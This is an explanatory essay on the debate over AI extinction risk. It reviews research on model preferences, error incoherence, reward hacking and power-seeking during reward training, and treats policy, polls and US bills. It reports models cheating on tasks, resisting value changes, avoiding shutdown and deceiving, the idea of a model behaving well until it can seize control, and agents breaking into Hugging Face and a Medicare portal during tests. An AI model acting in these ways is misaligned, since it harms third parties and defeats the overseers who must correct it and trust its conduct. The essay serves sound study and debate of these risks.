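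People who expect capable systems to become optimisers can reasonably see this as support for their view, but a system can have consistent preferences without having a single overriding goal. A person who wants friendship, interesting work and a decent garden, for example, can rank 500 outcomes without contradiction. The experiment also mostly measured what models preferred, not what they would do to get it.

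Another of its findings fits poorly with the picture of a steady optimiser. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices often do. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models care considerably about the long term, but this sort of discounting can also make an agent reverse its own plans. For example, an agent that divides the value of money by 1 plus the number of months it has to wait prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, because the later sum is worth only $750 to it. Offered the same choice a year in advance, it prefers the $1,500, which is worth about $107 to it compared with $77 for the $1,000, but it switches to the $1,000 when the year is up.

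The preferences themselves offer evidence for both sides. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave AI coercive power over others, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing than smaller ones to accept major changes to their values, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation would predict. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, although it had rejected the plan to give everyone tumours when Thorstad asked about it.

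That last result calls for caution because the researchers didn't ask GPT-4o to sacrifice an American. They inferred the trade-off from curves fitted to many choices in which the model had to answer "A" or "B", even if it would normally have said that neither was better. Still, the result suggests that a model's answer to a direct moral question may not reveal all the preferences that affect its other answers.

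### Failures that follow no plan

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models get things wrong. They wanted to know whether a model makes the same mistake each time, as it would if it were consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or different mistakes. Their measure starts from a standard equation:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 14, its bias is 4 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error is 16. If another model outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its bias is 0 but its variance is 16, so its mean squared error is also 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the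 second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of various sizes on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In all these settings, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because a model's longer attempts at a question were more incoherent than its shorter attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate.

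Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

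Critics of the standard fear see this as evidence that a capable AI is more likely to cause an industrial accident than to carry out a long plot against humanity. A takeover would need many steps. If a system has an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining the plan at each of 100 steps, it completes the plan only about 37 per cent of the time.

That conclusion calls for caution, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and this share can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger one has 5 and 15. Incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, even though variance falls by more than two-thirds. People who fear superintelligence would worry more about the larger model because it is more reliable.

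The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for them were not seriously wrong. They acknowledge that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Reward hacking occurs in this situation. A model might cheat on every attempt but use a different shortcut each time. Its methods would then be incoherent, but it would consistently fail to respect the user's intentions.

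The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Mazeika and colleagues combined many short answers, which averages out some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time. A model may have fairly stable preferences on average and still be erratic when it has to reason at length.

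### Whether reward training makes models seek power

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, reward training that makes a model better at pursuing goals might also make it more inclined towards self-preservation, deception and other means that suit many goals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson looked for this effect in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026). They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released versions saved at different points in training. Its reward training used automatic checks of answers in areas such as mathematics and coding.

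The researchers gave 16 of these versions the same 76 tasks. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people.

After training on example answers, the model showed such behaviour in 19 tasks (25.0 per cent). The number rose to 29 (38.2 per cent) after training on preferences and to 35 (46.1 per cent) early in the reward training, then fell to 9 (11.8 per cent) by the end.

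Critics of instrumental convergence can say that the stage of training which was supposed to encourage power-seeking reduced it. A model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, also showed less of it at the end of reward training (22.4 per cent) than after training on example answers (35.5 per cent). This also supports Heylighen's claim that language models have no built-in drive to preserve themselves, or at least shows that rewarding success doesn't inevitably produce such behaviour.

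But the larger model showed more of the behaviour than the 7-billion-parameter one at both points, and nearly twice as much at the end. This could support the view that these tendencies grow with capability, though two models from one family are weak evidence.

The rise and fall also depend on the judge. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final responses but only 55 per cent of those at the peak, little better than a coin toss. The fall is therefore better supported than the height of the peak. But the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have run out of space before reaching a plan that the judge could mark against them.

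Which tasks a model is rewarded for may matter more than any of this. Extra resources and the trust of powerful people don't help a model solve a set maths problem, so there is little reason to expect training on such problems to teach it to seek them. Training on long business or research projects could be different, because getting a bigger budget or stopping someone from cancelling the work often does help. As Alparslan and colleagues accept, the results don't show that reward training is safe in general, and they don't show whether the model has lost a tendency or merely expresses it less often.

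### How much this says about a superintelligence

Some of these findings should carry over to more capable systems. Loosemore conceded that a machine could follow a flawed objective against its makers' wishes, but thought such a machine would be too erratic to become dangerous. Current models cheat when told not to, yet they are good enough at mathematics and programming for companies to build businesses on them. So a system can disregard what people want in some situations and still be competent in others.

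The differences in cheating between companies' models are evidence on the other side. If training can reduce cheating this much, it would be strange to assume that developers can't influence the goals of future systems. To justify its estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance of extinction, MIRI needs a reason to think that these methods will fail when the stakes are highest.

A low rate of cheating could still carry a high risk of catastrophe. If a system did a million tasks a day and cheated on 0.8 per cent of them, it would cheat 8,000 times a day. Most of those cheats might be trivial, but the harm would depend on what the system controlled. Some agents have already caused trouble outside their tests. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

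The experiments provide the least evidence about the case that worries people most, in which a model behaves well only until it has a realistic chance of taking control of the world. None of these models had such a chance, so a model that was waiting for one could have behaved well in every test. Researchers can test whether a model gives in to smaller temptations, but they have to assume that it would respond similarly to a much larger one.

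The evidence of incoherence may also become outdated. Customers want agents that can finish long projects, so companies have a strong incentive to make them more reliable. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, and they expect other ways of correcting errors to help too. In the example of the 100-step plan, a system that caught nine out of ten of its own mistakes would finish about 90 per cent of the time instead of 37. Greater reliability would make a system with good aims more useful, but it would also make an indifferent one more dangerous, so it isn't safe to assume that AI systems will remain too incoherent to do serious harm.

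## How the positions shape public debate and policy

### From a view of the machine to a remedy

People who expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to humans by default have little trust in testing, because they think a dangerous system would behave well until it could defeat humans. MIRI therefore wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposals says a halt would have to be lasting, global and enforceable. If only one country stopped, a company elsewhere could still build one, and it would endanger everyone.

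Under such an agreement, countries would specify which activities they would ban, how they would check on one another and how they would respond to violations. They would monitor the advanced chips that AI developers need. MIRI would also restrict the publication of some technical advances, because they could defeat the monitoring. Suppose inspectors watch every site with more than 10,000 chips, and a superintelligence takes 50,000 chips to train. If someone publishes a method that needs a tenth as many, a developer can train one with 5,000 chips at a site nobody inspects.

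Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He asked governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict AI development if they later decide to. This is a much smaller request than a halt, and someone who put the risk at 5 per cent might support it as a precaution.

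Someone who sees AI as a fallible tool will find a global halt far too expensive, because the usual remedies deal with fallible tools quite well. Engineers test the product, companies secure it against intruders, and courts make a company pay when it harms someone. But these remedies depend on somebody surviving to learn from the failure, and liability also depends on the company being able to pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion considers a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

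Many people hold views in between. They think developers can probably make AI safe given enough time, so they want to slow the work down, or to let each stage go ahead only after a system has passed certain tests. By September 2026 even some heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted this because he feared that China would gain an advantage. His objection is serious for anyone who wants a slowdown in one country, and it is also why MIRI insists that a halt be global. An agreement that covers China would answer the objection but would be much harder to get.

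People who expect a superintelligence to reason its way to better goals could favor yet another policy, in which developers leave it free to revise its values. This would alarm anyone who thinks it might revise them in any direction. So far, the idea that a superintelligence would improve its own goals has influenced philosophers more than legislators.

### Two statements and a book

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI points out that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement named no remedy, so people who wanted better safety tests and people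 who wanted to close the laboratories could both sign it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, which makes sense if superintelligence is dangerous by default but seems perverse if it is a tool like any other.

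Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a month earlier. The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers. Like many of its more sympathetic critics, MacAskill accepted that the danger was serious but rejected the claim that catastrophe was nearly certain.

In January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) suspects this was because he had little to offer beyond what he now calls "layer-1" arguments, the ones that occur to people first and already have well-known replies. His main one was that an AI could not want to kill anybody unless it had wants. For a long time he avoided reading about the subject, as he had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody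 could read it and not become a vegetarian. When someone gave him a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than the reviews had led him to expect.

Gowers no longer thinks his old objections are enough to dismiss the subject. He says he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk, and hopes only to nudge readers into taking it seriously. His change of mind is modest, but it matters for public debate because many people still dismiss the fear for the reasons he used to give.

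His friend Jacob Tsimerman went further, announcing in the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal himself, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In September he announced that he was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel. Tsimerman was very worried about extinction, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so his move doesn't reflect fear alone. A Fields Medal also doesn't give anyone special knowledge of what training does to a machine's goals. But the two mathematicians' involvement suggests that people who are unusually good at finding flaws in arguments have examined the argument for extinction risk and don't think it is silly.

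### The autumn of 2026

The argument reached a much larger public that September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His post spread very widely, and politicians and company heads soon had to say where they stood.

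During this period, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake because some of Pinker's social media posts had annoyed him. Pinker declined in an open letter on 26 September, which said that competitive debates were a poor way to find the truth and set out his arguments instead. Alexander replied on 6 October that he agreed about debates, but had proposed one because California law did not allow him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would be satisfied by reading Pinker's own words back to him on a stage. Pinker answered with a long essay on 23 November.

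Pinker and Alexander argued heatedly but were not far apart on policy. Robbins observes in her satire that both think AI is dangerous, both want governments to regulate it and neither wants to ban it. MIRI would count them as allies of each other. They disagreed about how to regard people who expect doom. Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but thinks "doomerism may be counterproductive", while Alexander thinks that a famous intellectual who makes light of extinction may do great harm if he is wrong. Much of the public argument is about whether doomerism or making light of extinction is the worse mistake.

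### A warning, or poor security

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass an evaluation. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called this a "warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what people should expect of much stronger models if nobody could contain these. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems in nuclear plants, gave the more ordinary explanation that technology companies accept far weaker isolation than a nuclear plant would.

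The incident fits the fear that AI will be indifferent to human interests. The models went after something useful to improve their score, even though it belonged to another company, Hugging Face, and they didn't need to hate the company to do so. But they had nothing like the power to take over the world, and the immediate damage was limited.

Zack Korman argues for the ordinary explanation in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026). He writes about a different breach, which happened before the one at Hugging Face. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later by writing to Medicare's public email address, and the breach became public in September. The government says it has no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal health records.

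Korman thinks that those who warn of extinction have drawn the wrong lesson from such cases. In his view, they imagine a superintelligence that can get past any security control, which makes it true by definition that security can't contain one. Their only remaining hope is to give the machine the right goals, and he quotes an OpenAI researcher who says much the same. Korman concludes that "the doomers aren't warning of the risk; they are the risk," because he fears that companies that believe this argument will neglect the security controls they could be putting in place now.

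Korman is right that nobody should define superintelligence as invincible, but Bostrom's definition doesn't do that. Whether a system that greatly outperforms people could get through a particular barrier is a factual question, and the answer depends partly on the barrier. Korman's argument is weaker when he treats the two remedies as rivals, because they can be used together, as when a bank vets its staff and also keeps a vault. And MIRI, whose president he quotes, does not propose to rely on alignment, since it thinks nobody knows how to do it. Booth identifies Korman as the head of a start-up that sells oversight of AI agents, so he has an interest in the remedy he recommends, though that doesn't make him wrong about it.

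The two camps could at least agree that companies should have to report such incidents. People who believe in ordinary engineering need small failures to become public so that engineers can learn from them, and people who expect a catastrophe need them as evidence. Booth explains that California and New York require reports only when an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in property damage. OpenAI had no legal obligation to tell anyone about the Hugging Face incident.

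### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) immediately objected to the 2023 statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it. People still make this objection. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by several AI researchers, likewise opposed the focus on a rogue superintelligence. If they are right, a policy of entrusting AI to a few carefully supervised companies might make matters worse by concentrating control.

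Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) allows that superintelligence may be worth worrying about, but argues that AI is already dangerous because it makes mistakes and people trust it anyway. In the spring of 2026, a US military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support an armed boarding before officials looked at the report properly and called the operation off. The article also describes students who let chatbots do their thinking and graduate with weaker memories and less persistence.

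The ship is a good example because work on a superintelligence's goals would not have helped. The problem was that a chatbot produced a false statement and people acted on it, not that the chatbot was indifferent to the risk of war. The remedy is to have someone check such reports before planes take off, and a government could require that now, whatever its view on whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to human interests.

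Some critics say that AI companies talk about extinction for their own benefit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the motives they suggest: to make a product sound impressive enough to buy, to draw attention away from plagiarism and water use, and to frighten governments into letting only a few big companies build AI. He answers that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the company leaders who now give these warnings also gave them before they had companies.

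This convincingly answers the charge of bad faith. It is a weaker answer to Jacobin's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because even a sincere warning can draw attention away from present problems. To show that such warnings do harm, critics would need to find cases in which a legislature or newspaper dropped a present problem because it was focused on extinction. The article's examples show only that the present problems are real. Public opinion gives some reason to doubt that concern about extinction displaces concern about present problems. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten Americans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many want the same for protecting workers.

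A company can also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still favor regulation that serves its own interests. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and arguably made it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft fits the simple suspicion that a company prefers rules it finds tolerable better than it fits the theory of regulatory capture, since a company trying to shut out smaller rivals would be expected to ask for heavy rules.

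People who warn about AI face the same suspicion. After Coxon's resignation, a wave of posts accused them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread these accusations. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise the risk. Since both sides have funding, tracing it will not show whether an indifferent superintelligence is likely.

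### Stated probabilities of doom

Percentage estimates of the risk spread more readily than most claims in this debate. After Coxon resigned, his former colleague Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years, and that Anthropic was "trying its best". Tom's Hardware put the number in its headline and noted underneath that it was slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. Pinker mocks Alexander with a similar comparison, remarking that Alexander's estimate of one in five to one in three makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican presidential nomination.

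Such numbers are hard to compare because they can cover different periods and outcomes. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 0.5 per cent a year, while 10 per cent in ten years would be about 1 per cent a year. Hinton has also said he thinks the "existential threat" is more than 50 per cent, but he set no time limit on that estimate, and the phrase may cover more than extinction.

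MIRI's figure of "upward of 90%" applies only if governments do not step in soon. Someone who accepted 90 per cent, but thought there was an even chance that governments would step in and believed that doing so would remove the danger, should put the overall risk at 45 per cent, half the figure in a headline that leaves out the condition.

Robbins quotes Pinker, who describes estimates of the chance of human extinction as "moods with decimal points". The criticism has some merit. Anyone can check a forecaster's 30 per cent chance of rain by collecting a few hundred such forecasts and seeing whether it rained on about 30 per cent of those days, but nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way. People who have read the same arguments also give estimates ranging from 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, which suggests that the estimates depend a lot on temperament.

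Anyone who refuses to put a number on the risk still has to make a judgement about it. A government that does nothing, for example, is acting as though the risk were small. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and that some policy would remove a tenth of the risk. With a risk of *p*, the policy is worth 0.1 × *p* × 1,000 = 100*p*. If it costs 1 unit, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 per cent, so somebody at 5 per cent and somebody at 90 per cent should both support it. If it costs 50 units, *p* has to be above 50 per cent, and the same two people should disagree. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for deciding on cheap precautions such as incident reports. The decision on a global halt depends heavily on the estimate, so the lack of any way to check it is a real problem.

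Gowers gives a calculation of this kind on behalf of Tsimerman's institute. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The multiplication is right, but the 0.1 is a guess, and almost any guess multiplied by eight billion lives will make the work look worthwhile. The result also depends on the work actually reducing the risk. Research meant to make AI safe could make it more useful as well and so speed up its development, in which case the work might increase the expected number of deaths.

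### What the polls asked

Both sides also appeal to public opinion. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted between 24 and 28 September. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64 per cent said it was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Majorities in both parties said "too fast", with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans giving that answer.

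People can think this for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who said his main worry was losing his job, and who could picture self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night. The eight in ten who called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control may also have meant different things. Some may have imagined stopping a machine from seizing power, and others having a person check a computer's decision before a hospital acts on it.

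Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Together these make the 73 per cent that news reports quoted. Another 14 per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. Because "could" and "potentially" each allow for a remote possibility, a person who thought the chance was 1 in 200 might reasonably be somewhat concerned.

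The figure was much lower in a poll about what people thought likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, before the summer's incidents. In it, 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but 25 per cent both thought this and left AI out of their two most important issues. So about 2 of the 27 points, or roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6 per cent of all voters who did. Some of the others may feel that nothing can be done, but many people who answer "likely" don't seem to believe it in the way they believe their rent is going up.

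Concern has probably grown, although it is hard to say by how much. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how much "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" concerned them, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. That figure is not comparable with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, because Quinnipiac used the much weaker phrase "could potentially threaten". YouGov's own comparison over time is more useful. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Both groups had heard the same warnings, and it would be odd for the arguments alone to persuade only one side, so the answers probably also reflect how people feel about the companies and politicians in charge.

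None of these questions mentions indifference. Someone might be concerned about human survival because of a machine that pursues its own goals and gives people too little weight, a machine that hates people, as in films, a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or a chatbot that nearly starts a war with China. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose between two of the broader fears, 52 per cent were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33 per cent about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people. Both results show that the idea of a machine out of control is widespread, but not how many people accept that a superintelligence could understand human wishes and disregard them. To find that out, a pollster would have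 to describe that idea and its rivals.

The polls are much more informative about which policies people would accept. Quinnipiac University found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and CBS News also reports that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it. MIRI can cite the public's worry, but not yet its support for a halt. Pinker's allies can't claim that the public trusts engineers to solve the problems, because Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

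### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

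The FRONTIER Act requires the least of companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the original version in July with support from the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. A law like this mainly addresses the fear that companies will hide what they know. It suits people who think faults will emerge in time and someone will fix them, provided outsiders can see them.

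Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The bill addresses the fear that a dangerous model will reach the public, whether the danger comes from its users or from the model itself. It would do less about models that cause trouble before anyone applies to release them, such as those that broke into Hugging Face while still being tested.

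The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, and it would require models to meet government safety standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, a remedy that someone who sees AI as a fallible tool would choose. Such liability would fit the Medicare breach well, since the agent got into a system whose owner had never agreed to deal with it.

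The same draft contains the provision closest to MIRI's concerns. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research, which Good thought would lead to an intelligence explosion. A limit on growth has an advantage over any test because it doesn't depend on catching a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. But it would bind only companies under American law. MIRI would regard it as a way to gain time and would still want the treaty.

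The three proposals do little about the harms Jacobin describes. A limit on how advanced a model may become would not have stopped an analyst from believing a chatbot's account of a ship's cargo, and would not help the truck driver in Minnesota.

Hashim and colleagues consider delay the biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but only against a danger that somebody had noticed.
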